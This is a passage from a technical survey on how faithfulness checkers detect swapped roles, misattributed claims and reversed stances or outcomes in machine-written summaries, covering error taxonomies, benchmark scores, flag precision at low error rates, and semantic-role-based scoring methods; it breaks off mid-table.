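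All this matters when someone reports a checker's recall, the share of real errors that it flags. Suppose a test contains 100 entity errors, of which 90 are wrong names and 10 are role swaps. A checker that finds every wrong name and no swaps has a recall of 90% on entity errors and 0% on role swaps. More generally, let *s* be the share of entity errors that are swaps and *m* the share of entity errors that the checker misses. In the worst case every missed error is a swap, so the only guarantee is

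recall on swaps ≥ 1 − m/s

and when *m* is as large as *s* or larger, there is no guarantee at all. If one entity error in ten is a swap, a checker needs 96% recall on the whole class to guarantee even 60% on swaps. Pagnoni and colleagues do not report *s* for their data. When they compared automatic checkers, they also grouped predicate, entity and circumstance errors together, so a checker that did well on that group might mostly have been good at spotting wrong dates.

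### Coarser schemes

Later researchers have mostly reduced the number of classes. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined the labels of four datasets into a grid that sorts errors by whether they are in a noun phrase or a predicate, and by whether they misrepresent the source (intrinsic) or add something to it (extrinsic). They dropped discourse errors as too rare. While combining nine datasets for a wider benchmark, they also found 100 summaries that one dataset had labelled faithful and another unfaithful, and FRANK was one of the conflicting datasets in every case.

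Separating intrinsic from extrinsic errors does help somewhat. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether metrics gave a correct summary a lower score after a person inserted a single error into it. ROUGE-2 lowered the score for 86% of extrinsic entity errors but only 66% of intrinsic ones, a gap that would be lost in a single figure for entity errors. QAFactEval, which asks questions about the summary and compares the answers with the article, did about the same on both (90% and 91%).

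But Ma and colleagues class at least one stance inversion as extrinsic. An article in that test said that the footballer Jordan Henderson had urged a teammate to sign a new contract, and the altered summary said he had "discouraged" him. Their intrinsic entity errors also include some that are not inversions, such as a drug haul valued at the wrong sum of money.

*UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) uses just four classes of error to evaluate nine summarizers on texts from nine domains, including news, medical papers and meetings. An *out-of-article error* adds something the source does not support. An *entity error* is a wrong name, number, pronoun or main subject. A *relation error* is a wrong verb, preposition or adjective that distorts how things relate, and a *sentence error* is a statement that contradicts the source as a whole. "Norvik Shipping sued the Harbour Board" fits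 the last three about equally well, because the subject is wrong, the relation between the parties is distorted, and the statement contradicts the source.

The ambiguity affects how to read the results. Lee and colleagues found no relation errors by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 2.1 on most kinds of text, with long dialogues the exception. The models may still have confused who did what to whom, because annotators could have recorded those mistakes as entity or sentence errors. Readers can't check this from the published categories.

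There are good reasons to use few classes. Lee and colleagues wanted a task that crowd workers could manage. In *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries* (2024), Xu, Su and colleagues put error types into the prompts of model judges. They argue that models handle a simple list more easily and that finer labels are noisier because datasets apply them differently. FRANK's kappa of 0.39 supports their argument.

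Even with fewer classes, high agreement does not guarantee correct labels. In a trial by Lee and colleagues, workers' agreement on whether a sentence was faithful rose from 0.28 to 0.63 (on a scale similar to kappa) once they could see a language model's verdict and its reasons. The researchers argued that the workers had not simply copied the model, since the workers overruled 19% of the errors it flagged. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, had two experts relabel a sample of those sentences and found that the workers' wrong labels matched the model's verdict 95% of the time. When Min and colleagues instead showed workers arguments for and against each sentence, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct statements passed) was 93%, compared with 80% for the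 earlier labels, although agreement was slightly lower, at 0.58 against 0.60.

### Five questions for labelling a statement

Adding more classes would probably lower agreement further. Annotators can instead ask a few narrow questions about each statement, alongside a dataset's existing scheme. Nobody has measured how well people agree on the answers to the questions below, so anyone who adopts them should first have two people label a sample independently.

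The first step is to split the generated sentence into single statements and replace each pronoun with the name it stands for. Each statement is assumed to describe the same event as the source unless the text indicates otherwise.

1. Are all the participants in the source? If not, the statement contains an invention.
2. Does the source report this relation, or its opposite? If it reports neither, the relation is unsupported. "Hale hired Reis" names two real people, but nothing in the source concerns hiring.
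3. Does the source join the participants in the same way? If the one who acted and the one acted upon have exchanged places, this is a role inversion.
4. Does the source credit the statement to the same person? If not, this is a claimant inversion.
5. Does the position or result point the same way? If not, this is a stance inversion when it concerns someone's view and an outcome inversion when it concerns a result.

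The procedure ends if the answer to question 1 or 2 is "no". Otherwise, the last three questions all apply, because a statement can contain more than one inversion. The exception is verbs of saying, such as "told", for which question 3 is skipped because it would count every wrong claimant as a wrong participant too. For "The judge sued Norvik Shipping", the answer to question 3 is "no". This error is recorded as a wrong participant, separately from role inversions, because the judge has taken the Board's place but the Board has not taken his.

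The table applies the questions to the four Harbour Board inversions and adds the labels that the other schemes would probably give them.

| Generated statement | "No" to question | Inversion | FRANK | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvik Shipping sued the Harbour Board. | 3 | role | entity | entity, relation or sentence |
| Hale told the court that the Board had ignored Reis's warning. | 4 | claimant | entity | entity or sentence |
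| Hale agreed with what Reis said. | 5 | stance | predicate | relation or sentence |
| The judge upheld the Board's claim. | 5 | outcome | predicate | relation or sentence |

"The judge ordered Norvik to pay the Board's costs" fails questions 3 and 5, because it swaps the payer and the payee and presents the wrong side as the winner.

### Hard cases

**Buying and selling.** If a source says that Norvik sold a tug to the Board, "The Board bought a tug from Norvik" is faithful, despite its different subject and verb. "The Board sold a tug to Norvik" and "Norvik bought a tug from the Board" both describe the same false event. Under the FRANK definitions, the first looks like an entity error because the names are swapped, and the second like a predicate error because the verb has changed instead. Annotators who write down who handed over the tug and who received it before answering question 3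 will classify both as role inversions. The same method works for lending and borrowing, or beating and losing to someone.

**Shared actions.** Some actions have no direction. If the Board met Norvik, then Norvik met the Board, so the order of the names doesn't matter. The order can matter with "agreed with", since "Hale agreed with Reis" suggests that Reis spoke first. A summary can add a direction that the source leaves open, for example by turning "the tug and the ferry collided" into "the tug hit the ferry". That detail is unsupported, but it isn't an inversion because the source gave no direction to reverse.

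**Irony.** If Hale, asked about the spill, told reporters that Norvik had done "a wonderful job of keeping the harbour clean", a summary saying that he praised the company would match his words but reverse his position. It would count as a stance inversion under question 5. The labeller has to answer according to what the source shows Hale meant. If the source leaves real doubt, it is better to mark the statement as unclear and exclude it when calculating a checker's recall than to force a label.

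**Views reported but not endorsed.** A judge may set out Norvik's argument that the Board was careless before ruling on it. A summary that says "The judge said that the Board was careless" contains a claimant inversion, because the claim is Norvik's and the judge only repeated it. A summary that says "The Board was careless" only omits the claimant. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which classifies errors in summaries of conversations, separates the two problems. It uses "speaker misattribution" when the summary mixes up speakers and "viewpoint distortion" when it presents what someone said as fact.

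### How much an inversion matters

A label identifies the kind of error but not how much harm the error could do. If a report says that Reis offered Hale her hand when Hale had offered his, the roles are inverted but hardly anyone is harmed. If the report wrongly says that the Board won, a reader may rely on it to advise an insurer or write a headline.

Pagnoni and colleagues acknowledge that errors differ in importance, but they count a summary as incorrect if even one sentence contains an error of any class. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes an earlier framework for grading hallucinations as mild, moderate or alarming. Min and colleagues include something like severity by defining a sentence error as one that needs major revision or removal. The amount of revision is a bad measure of how serious an inversion is, because correcting "upheld" to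 "rejected" changes only one word, while a clumsy but harmless paragraph may need a complete rewrite.

It makes more sense to grade an inversion by what a reader who believed it would get wrong:

| Grade | Effect on a reader who believes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Would judge and do nothing differently | Who offered a hand to whom |
| Medium | Would misjudge a person or a side issue | Hale agreed with Reis's testimony |
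| High | Would get the main point wrong, or act on a false belief | The judge upheld the Board's claim |

The grade depends on who will read the text. For someone following the lawsuit, the error about Hale's position has medium severity, but the Board, which employs him, could dismiss him over it. Whoever sets up a test should therefore decide who the readers are and grade the errors before running any checker, so that its results can't influence the grades. Recall should then be calculated separately for each grade, because a checker that catches nine inversions out of ten isn't useful if the one it misses reverses the verdict.

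## Test sets and scores for judging a checker

Measuring a checker's recall requires statements with known errors. Researchers either collect real errors from models or insert errors into correct text. Real errors are what a checker will face in use, but few of them are inversions, and someone has to find and label each one. Inserted errors are quick to make, and the tester knows exactly what is wrong, but they may be easier to spot than real ones.

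### Errors that models really made

The best-known public collections pool smaller datasets that people labelled by hand. Tang, Goyal and colleagues built the AggreFact benchmark from nine datasets of news summaries. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) combined its two halves, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, with eight other datasets to form LLM-AggreFact. The additions include summaries of meetings and interviews, answers to experts' questions and responses from search engines. The maintainers later added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Each item has a document, a claim and a label for whether the document supports the claim. Models wrote nearly all the claims, and nobody deliberately added errors to them.

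The public ranking uses balanced accuracy, averaged so that each dataset counts equally. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max as the leader on 15 November 2026, with 79.5%. Cloudflare's Clef had 79.0%, Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev 78.7% each, and Liquid AI's d1-ultra 78.5%. All five are *decision models*, which answer a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. Hobbs and Hinson sell a competing checker, for which they measured 79.51%, with a 95% interval of 78.47% to 80.53%. That interval is about twice as wide as the gap between first and fifth place, so the order of the top five means little. In 2024 the best score on the original ten datasets was GPT-4's 75.3%.

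None of these figures measures how well a checker catches inversions. Most inversions contradict their source, but the labels distinguish only supported from unsupported claims. *MiniCheck* explains that a separate label for contradictions would have had few examples. If 5% of the unsupported claims in every dataset were inversions, a checker that missed all of them would score only 2.5 points lower than an otherwise identical checker that caught them all.

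Some evidence points the other way. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) describes "entity-swap" errors as a large share of AggreFact's unsupported claims. But it gives no count, and "swap" here may mean replacing one name with another rather than exchanging two.

The CNN/Daily Mail part of AggreFact is the closest to an overseer's job, because it pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences. Only 57 of its 558 test items are unsupported. A commercial decision model that Hobbs and Hinson tested on this set passed 97% of the supported items but caught 21 of the 57 unsupported ones. Their own product, which breaks a summary into parts and checks each part with more than one model, caught 33. Most of the errors that only their product caught were a single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary, such as two sides swapped or a wrong time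 or quantity. AI agents sorted these errors without a human check, and Hobbs and Hinson don't report how many were swaps.

Balanced accuracy can also hide which kind of error a checker makes more often. In a test by do Rosario and Atef, Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked the same 495 claims and scored almost equally, at 73.3% and 73.8%. Jev wrongly accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 28, but Jev wrongly rejected 25 fewer supported claims. This difference matters to someone who has to keep false statements out of a published report.

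### Errors inserted on purpose

Inserted errors can be misleadingly easy to detect. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) tested checkers on 150 items from FactCC, an older set in which a program had replaced names, dates, numbers or pronouns, or added a negation. SummaC, a checker based on entailment, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.8% on these items, but only 58.8% on SummEdits, the harder set that the same researchers went on to build.

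SummEdits starts from summaries that an annotator has checked against the document and found accurate and well written. GPT-3.5 Turbo then makes many small edits to each summary, only some of which change its meaning. The same annotator labels each edited version as consistent, inconsistent or borderline, and the researchers discard the borderline ones.

In one summary of a Shakespeare scene, Cominius warns that a man's alliance with the Volscians will endanger Rome. One edit changes "alliance" to "collaboration", which is harmless. Another swaps the two parties, so that Cominius warns that an alliance with the Romans will endanger the Volscians, and the sentence is still fluent.

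The finished set has 6,348 edited summaries in ten domains, from US bills to sales calls, and 37% of them are consistent. Annotators reached a kappa of 0.92 after borderline cases were removed. Each domain cost about $300, which Laban and colleagues estimate is a twentieth of the price of conventional labelling.

GPT-4, the best model tested, had a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with an estimated 90.9% for people. It did best on inserted negations (92.7%) and worst on antonyms (81.3%) and changed names or phrases (82.2%). Those last two types are the most likely to contain inversions, though neither consists only of inversions. Across 13 checkers, balanced accuracy averaged 59.2% on summaries with one type of edit and 74.1% on those with four, so a test that puts several errors in each item will make a checker look better.

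*InFi-Check* inserts errors through a more elaborate process. Language models summarised BBC News articles and Wikipedia pages, matched each summary sentence to the source sentences behind it and rewrote any sentence that lacked support. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet then altered the summaries using nine methods, grouped under six of the FRANK classes. GPT-4.1 filtered the results, leaving a test set of 252 correct summaries and 267 faulty ones. Three annotators checked a sample of 140 and found problems in two, both labelled correct.

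The table shows GPT-4o's results when the prompt included one worked example. "Flagged" counts the faulty summaries in which it reported any error, and "named" counts those in which it also gave the right error class.

| Class | What the builders changed | Items | Flagged | Named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Replaced a relation, or turned a forecast into a fact | 85 | 82 | 72 |
| Entity | Replaced a name, or shortened a phrase until it was wrong | 21 | 17 | 13 |
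| Circumstance | Changed a detail such as a number | 29 | 28 | 13 |
| Coreference | Changed a pronoun, or merged two sentences under one subject | 64 | 59 | 48 |
| Discourse link | Reversed the order of two events, or cause and effect | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Out of article | Added unsupported detail | 38 | 38 | 36 |

GPT-4o flagged 236 of the 267 faulty summaries, a recall of 88%, but only 12 of the 30 with a reversed link. With so few items, its true recall on reversed links could be from about 25% to 58%. o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also had trouble, passing 11 and 15 of the 30 as correct, respectively. These models are no longer current, so the contrast between classes is more informative than the exact figures.

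The reversals in this class concern time and cause rather than who did what. In one example, the source sentence says Disney announced delays after a Hollywood labour dispute was settled, and the altered version puts the settlement after the announcement. The closest example to a role or claimant inversion is under coreference. In the source, a newspaper had reported some charges and a district attorney had not answered requests for comment, but the merged sentence says the newspaper did not answer. The table doesn't show recall on role inversions because no row contains only exchanged participants.

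The same researchers trained two small models, called InFi-Checkers, on 15,660 examples made with the same nine methods. Each missed one of the 30 reversed links. But when DeepSeek-V3.2 inserted the errors instead of GPT-4o and Claude, the Llama-based version's accuracy at naming entity errors fell from 90% to 38%. That version's balanced accuracy at telling faulty summaries from correct ones was 94% on the original test set and 79% on FRANK, whose errors are real. GPT-4o, which had no such training, dropped from 90% to 77%. Scores on inserted errors can therefore show which kinds of error are hard for a checker, but they are a poor predictor of its performance on real text.

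### How far to trust the labels

If a test set's label is wrong, a checker that judges the text correctly is marked wrong. Laban and colleagues reviewed 101 AggreFact summaries that the dataset labels as consistent but in which GPT-4 had reported an error. An annotator found that GPT-4's explanation identified a real error, at least in part, in 80 of them. At least 6% of all AggreFact labels are therefore wrong, and the true share may be higher because the review covered only this kind of disagreement.

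In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reported a fuller review of two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge every summary, give a reason and quote the faulty words. A case counted as disputed if the two models and the original label did not all agree. Two of the researchers separately reviewed all 41 disputed cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval, then discussed their disagreements. Any disagreements that remained were settled by a majority vote among the original label, the two models and the two reviewers.

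The published percentages imply that 22 of the 41 reviewed QAGS-C labels changed, which is 9% of the whole set. Sixteen summaries went from consistent to inconsistent and six went the other way, raising the share of inconsistent summaries from 51.9% to 56.2%. In SummEval, 78 of the 100 reviewed labels changed, and the inconsistent share rose from 18.4% to 20.5%.

| Plain accuracy on QAGS-C | Original labels | Revised labels |
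|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% |

The revision widened Gemini's lead from under 2 points to 6. On SummEval the accuracies rose by about 2 and 4 points, but these figures are partly extrapolated from the 100 reviewed cases.

The method tends to favour the two models. The reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding, and a persuasive explanation may have swayed them. When both models disagreed with the original label, changing it could only raise both their scores. The review also couldn't find fluent inversions that the original annotators and both models had missed, because cases on which they all agreed never reached the reviewers. Atasoy and colleagues did not sort the changed labels by type of error, so the study doesn't show whether inversions are more likely than other errors to be mislabelled.

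### Building minimal pairs from one's own documents

Since the public sets reveal so little about inversions, anyone who depends on a checker should also test it on the kind of documents they handle. The basic unit of such a test is a *minimal pair*, two texts that differ only in the relation under test, such as "The Harbour Board sued Norvik Shipping" and "Norvik Shipping sued the Harbour Board". Pairs like this make a bad test on their own, because a program could get them all right by flagging every sentence in which the names come in a different order from the source, without identifying who sued whom.

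The cure is to add true sentences with the names reversed and false ones with the names in their original order:

| | Names in the source's order | Names reversed |
|---|---|---|
| True | The Harbour Board took Norvik Shipping to court. | Norvik Shipping was sued by the Harbour Board. |
| False | The Harbour Board was sued by Norvik Shipping. | Norvik Shipping sued the Harbour Board. |

The same program now flags both sentences in the right-hand column, one true and one false, and its balanced accuracy falls to 50%. A program that flags every passive does no better, because each row contains one passive.

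Other kinds of inversion need controls of their own:

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | The Board ignored a warning about a valve, Reis testified. | The Board ignored a warning about a valve, Hale testified. |
| Stance | Hale did not accept what Reis said. | Hale did not dispute what Reis said. |
| Outcome | The judge did not uphold the Board's claim. | The judge did not reject the Board's claim. |

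The stance and outcome sentences all contain "not", so a checker can't succeed by treating negation as a sign of error. The test should also include pairs without negation, such as "The judge dismissed the Board's claim" and "The judge upheld the Board's claim".

The SummEdits procedure adapts well to testing for role and stance inversions. SummEdits used about 40 documents for most domains. The tester picks statements in which either party could plausibly fill either role, confirms each one against the source, and writes true and false versions with at most one change of meaning. A second person labels the versions without knowing which are meant to be false, and the tester drops any that the two label differently. If a language model writes the versions, it should not be the model under test.

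Each statement should appear both alone and inside a summary of normal length, because results on CNN/Daily Mail suggest that checkers miss a single wrong detail among correct ones. Anyone who adjusts a prompt or a cut-off should do so on one group of documents and test on another, because using the same group for both can inflate the score. A combination of Do Rosario and Atef's two checkers scored 75.8% when they chose its cut-off on the same claims they scored, and 74.1% when they chose it on different ones.

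A strict scoring rule gives credit for a set of four sentences only if the checker passes both true ones and flags both false ones. Random guessing succeeds on one set in 16 on average, and a checker that flags everything never succeeds. Recall and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct statements the checker wrongly flags, still need separate figures because they determine how useful the checker is in practice.

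### What a flag is worth

Test sets contain far more errors than ordinary text. Half the summaries in the *InFi-Check* test and 63% of those in SummEdits are faulty. In real use, inversions may affect about one statement in a hundred, a rate between those Kochelka and colleagues measured for large and small models.

Suppose a checker with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate screens 10,000 statements, of which 100 are inverted. It flags 80 of the inverted statements and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 correct ones. Its balanced accuracy is (80% + 95%) / 2 = 87.5%, but only 80 of its 575 flags, or about 14%, are right. On a set with the same mix of faulty and correct items as *InFi-Check*, about 94% of its flags would be right.

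In general, if *p* is the share of statements that are inverted, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is small, the false-alarm rate matters most. All three checkers below have a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, and the counts are for the same 10,000 statements.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Inversions caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
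|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 95 | 1,980 | 5% |
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 76% | 1% | 76 | 99 | 43% |

A checker whose flags are mostly wrong can still save work. With the checker in the middle row, a reviewer compares the 575 flagged statements with the source instead of all 10,000, and 20 inversions remain among the 9,425 it passed. But after a few dozen false alarms, the reviewer may stop looking carefully. Accuracy doesn't help in choosing a checker here, because the middle one gets 94.9% of the statements right, while a program that never flags anything gets 99%.

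Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires many correct statements. If a checker raises no false alarms on 100 of them, its true rate could still be about 3%, which would mean nearly 300 false alarms in the example. Several hundred correct passives and paraphrases are therefore as important to the test as the inversions.

### Recall for each kind of inversion

An overall recall figure depends on the mix of errors in the test. GPT-4o's 88% on *InFi-Check* combines 40% on reversed links with about 95% on everything else, and reversed links made up only 11% of the errors. If they made up half, the same model's recall would be about 67%. Readers who have separate recall figures for each type of error can reweight them to suit their own documents. Court reports, for example, offer many chances to swap the parties, while interviews offer more chances to credit a remark to the wrong speaker.

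Separate figures for each kind of error also show weaknesses that the total hides, such as when a checker finds every wrong name but no swapped roles. But ten errors of a kind are too few to measure recall precisely. With 100, a checker that catches 80 has a true recall of roughly 71% to 87%, a range narrow enough to tell a weakness from chance.

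## Checking who did what with semantic role labeling

Semantic role labeling marks each verb's participants and their roles, so a program can use it to look for swapped roles. The program labels the source and the generated text, matches each generated fact to the closest source fact, and compares the two role by role. The most important roles are the *agent*, who acts, and the *patient*, who is acted upon.

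### Facts as rows of slots

*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (Fan, Aumiller and Gertz, 2023) introduces a score called SRLScore that follows this plan. It turns each verb in a text into a *tuple*, a row of seven slots: agent, negation, relation (the verb itself), patient, recipient, time and location. "The Harbour Board sued Norvik Shipping" fills only the agent, relation and patient slots.

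The labels come from AllenNLP, a ready-made program that numbers a verb's participants according to the PropBank convention. ARG0 is usually the agent and ARG1 the patient, but the meanings of the higher numbers depend on the verb. ARG2, for example, can be a recipient, an instrument or an attribute. Fan and colleagues always treat it as the recipient, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

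Let *f* be a tuple from the summary and *g* one from the source. The support that *g* gives *f* is

support(*f*, *g*) = Σ *wᵢ* · sim(*fᵢ*, *gᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of slot *i* (1/7 by default), sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, and both sums cover only the slots that *f* fills. The division keeps a summary from losing points for leaving out a date. For each summary tuple the program takes the best support that any source tuple offers, and it averages the results over the *N* tuples in the summary:

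SRLScore = (1/*N*) Σ max support(*f*, *g*)

The similarity can be an exact match, the share of the slot's words that also appear in the source's slot, or the closeness of *word vectors*, which are lists of numbers that represent what words mean.

### The Board and Norvik, slot by slot

Suppose the source sentence is "The Harbour Board sued Norvik Shipping" and the program uses exact matching.

| Generated sentence | Agent | Relation | Patient | Score |
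|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvik Shipping sued the Harbour Board. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Norvik Shipping was sued by the Harbour Board, labelled correctly. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 |
| The same passive, with Norvik mislabelled as agent and the Board as patient. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The inverted sentence matches only the verb. A bag-of-words comparison, which ignores position, would match both names and the verb and score it 3/3. In the last two rows, one labelling mistake makes an accurate passive sentence look exactly like an inversion. If the program mislabelled a passive sentence in the source this way, the inverted sentence would score 3/3.

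Even correct labels can produce misleading scores. AllenNLP includes the word "by" in the agent's slot, so "by the Harbour Board" fails an exact match with "the Harbour Board" and the true passive drops to 2/3. Matching by shared words raises that score to 0.92, since three of the four words agree, but it also raises the scores of inversions. If the source sentence is "The mayor praised the minister", the inverted version scores 2/3 because both exchanged slots still share the word "the".

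Correct details also raise an inverted sentence's score. If *n* slots have content and only the agent and patient have changed places, exact matching gives a score of (*n* − 2)/*n*. That is 1/3 for a sentence with only a verb, agent and patient, and 3/5 once it includes the right date and place. An inverted sentence can also score higher by partly matching an unrelated fact in the source. If the source mentions that Norvik once warned the Board, the tuple for that warning matches "Norvik sued the Board" in two slots out of three.

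### Partial credit and human ratings

Fan and colleagues compared SRLScore with human ratings of factual consistency on three sets of summaries. The table shows the correlations, using the similarity measure that did best on each set. BARTScore rates a summary by the probability a language model assigns to it.

| Score | QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail | QAGS, XSum | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
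| BARTScore, trained on CNN/Daily Mail | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| SRLScore with three slots | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| SRLScore with seven slots | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| SRLScore with seven slots and coreference | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

SRLScore tracks human judgment better than ROUGE does, and seven slots work better than three. But Fan and colleagues found no significant difference between SRLScore and the other scores designed for factual consistency, partly because the datasets are small. SRLScore's correlation with human judgment on XSum is also weak, at 0.20. Linking pronouns to names helped on XSum but increased processing time from about 2 seconds per summary to 19.

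In two of their examples, SRLScore differs widely from the human ratings. In the first, the source reported that the cricketer Chris Tremlett had announced his retirement, and the summary called him James Tremlett. The human raters gave the summary 0, but its SRLScore was 0.87. In the second, the source said that the head of the advertising group Dentsu was "to step down" following an employee's suicide, and the summary said he would "resign" after a worker killed herself. The human raters gave this summary 1, but its SRLScore was 0.10.

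People tend to fail a summary over a single mistake, but SRLScore averages the scores of its facts. A summary with nine perfect facts and one inverted fact scores (9 + 1/3)/10, or 0.93. A faithful summary of ten facts that replaces two verbs with synonyms loses a third of a point on each, so it also scores 0.93. Someone looking for inversions should therefore ignore the average and read the lowest-scoring facts next to their best matches in the source, which is easy because SRLScore keeps the tuples.

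### Letting a classifier compare the facts

FineGrainFact, the checker from *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization*, uses the same kind of labels but has no fixed rule for comparing slots. It extracts every verb and its participants from the source and the summary, then converts each of these facts into a list of numbers. For each summary fact, the model gives more weight to source facts that seem related. A classifier trained on 3,689 human-labelled summaries then estimates the probability of each of four types of error.

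The table gives its F1 for each type. F1 here combines recall with the share of flags that are right, and 100 is perfect.

| Type of error | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase, added from outside the source | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| Predicate, added from outside the source | 64.3 | 52.2 |
| Noun phrase, misrepresents the source | 46.5 | 63.0 |
| Predicate, misrepresents the source | 42.6 | 51.5 |

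Most inversions belong in the last two rows, where the XSum results are poor. The researchers suspect that the model learned a shortcut from XSum's heavy rewording and classifies a faulty summary that shares few words with the article as adding outside material. On CNN/Daily Mail, the model did best on misrepresented noun phrases. That row should contain most role inversions, but it also includes every other kind of wrong name.

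The role labels contributed little to these results. Averaged over the error types, FineGrainFact's F1 was 46.4, compared with 45.1 for a plain BERT classifier trained on the same data. On summaries from the newest systems in the collection, FineGrainFact's F1 was only 35.1.

The labels were more useful for finding evidence. On a set of claims with known supporting or refuting sentences, FineGrainFact's five highest-ranked source facts included 68% of the right ones, compared with 53% for BERT. A reviewer could use that list even when the verdict is wrong. The list would not have helped with the summary that wrongly called Sussex commissioner Katy Bourne the commissioner of West Sussex. FineGrainFact reported no error there, and none of its top five facts contained her name. Several contained only "she" or "her", and the researchers suspect that the model failed to connect the pronouns with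 Bourne.

### Grammar links and meaning graphs

Before SRLScore, Goyal and Durrett (2020) compared smaller units in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*. They split each generated sentence into *dependency arcs*, the grammatical links between pairs of words, such as the link from "sued" to its subject. A model judged whether the source supported each arc, and the sentence's score was the average across its arcs. In "Norvik Shipping sued the Harbour Board", the links from the verb to its subject and object are both wrong, but the correct links inside the two names raise the average. Goyal and Durrett also tried scoring a sentence by its worst arc, but the results were very unstable. A later version of the method, in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), nevertheless failed a summary if any arc was unsupported.

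One of their experiments gives reason for caution about training a checker on swapped words. They trained one model on false sentences made by randomly swapping words of the same part of speech, and another on the output of a paraphrasing program, using its lowest-ranked paraphrases as the errors. The table shows the percentage of arcs that each model judged correctly.

| Training data | Swapped words | Paraphrases | Synonyms |
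|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 98.5 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Paraphrases | 90.2 | 88.4 | 82.9 |

The first model was nearly perfect on its own kind of error but rejected most harmless synonyms, apparently because it had learned to treat new words as mistakes. The second model scored eight points lower on swapped words but far higher on paraphrases and synonyms. On a fourth set, which tested for invented material, it scored 74.8 to the first model's 80.0.

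*FactGraph* (Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues, 2022) objected that judging arcs one at a time ignores how the whole sentence fits together. It converted the sentences of both texts into *Abstract Meaning Representation* (AMR) graphs, in which the nodes are concepts and the labelled connections are roles. AMR leaves out most of the grammar, so an active sentence and its passive should produce the same graph. A neural network takes the graphs and the texts as input and classifies each summary sentence as factual or not. Its balanced accuracy was 86.3% on a test set of 600 labelled summaries, compared with 83.9% for FactCC+, a classifier that doesn't use graphs. But when *FineGrainFact* adapted FactGraph to name the type of error, the adapted version did worse than plain BERT.

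Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *AMRFact*, used the same notation to generate errors. Their program picks a verb in the graph of a correct summary, swaps its agent and patient, and converts the graph back into a sentence. This produces true role inversions in reasonably natural English. Other edits replace names, reverse verbs or change dates. A filter then discards results that still follow from the original summary or stray too far from the article. Fewer than 8,000 of about 140,000 altered sentences made it into the final data. Qiu and colleagues trained an ordinary text classifier on these examples, so the finished checker uses no graphs.

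It reached a balanced accuracy of 72.3% on CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 64.1% on XSum. Without the training examples for entity errors, accuracy fell to 70.8% and 62.1%, a drop about as large as the margins of error. Those examples include both exchanged roles and replaced names and numbers, so even a clear drop would not have shown how much the exchanged roles contributed.

### Questions and answers in place of labels

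Few people can read PropBank labels or AMR graphs, which makes it hard to have humans check them. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, therefore write each link between a verb and a participant as a short question with its answer. Their method, QASemConsistency, generates these pairs from the output and tests each one against the whole source. "Norvik Shipping sued the Harbour Board" produces two pairs:

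| Question | Answer | Supported by the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued someone? | Norvik Shipping | No |
| Who did someone sue? | the Harbour Board | No |

A claimant inversion shows up in the same way. If the output says "Tom Hale told the court that the Board had ignored a warning", the question-answer pair "Who told someone something? Tom Hale" fails and the pair "Who was told something? the court" passes, so the reviewer can see which part of the sentence to correct.

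Reported claims need care, however, because a question-answer pair can drop the attribution. The same sentence also produces "Who ignored something? the Board", which omits "told the court". The source reports this only as Reis's testimony, and Hale disputes it. A strict checker would reject the pair even if it came from a faithful sentence that credited the testimony to Reis.

Cattan and colleagues had crowd workers judge the pairs in two steps. The workers first marked whether the source mentioned or implied each answer. If it did not, every pair with that answer automatically counted as unsupported. They then judged the remaining pairs, with all the questions about one verb shown together. An inversion keeps the source's names, so it should pass the first step and fail the second, whereas an invented name should fail the first. The second step also catches other misused details, such as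 a real place given as the location of the wrong event.

Three trained workers judged every pair, and the majority judgment stood. The set contains 3,098 pairs from three kinds of text. The table gives agreement as Fleiss' kappa, and its last three columns show the balanced accuracy of automatic detectors on the test half of the data. TRUE and MiniCheck are entailment models.

| Generated text | Pairs | Agreement | GPT-4o | MiniCheck | TRUE |
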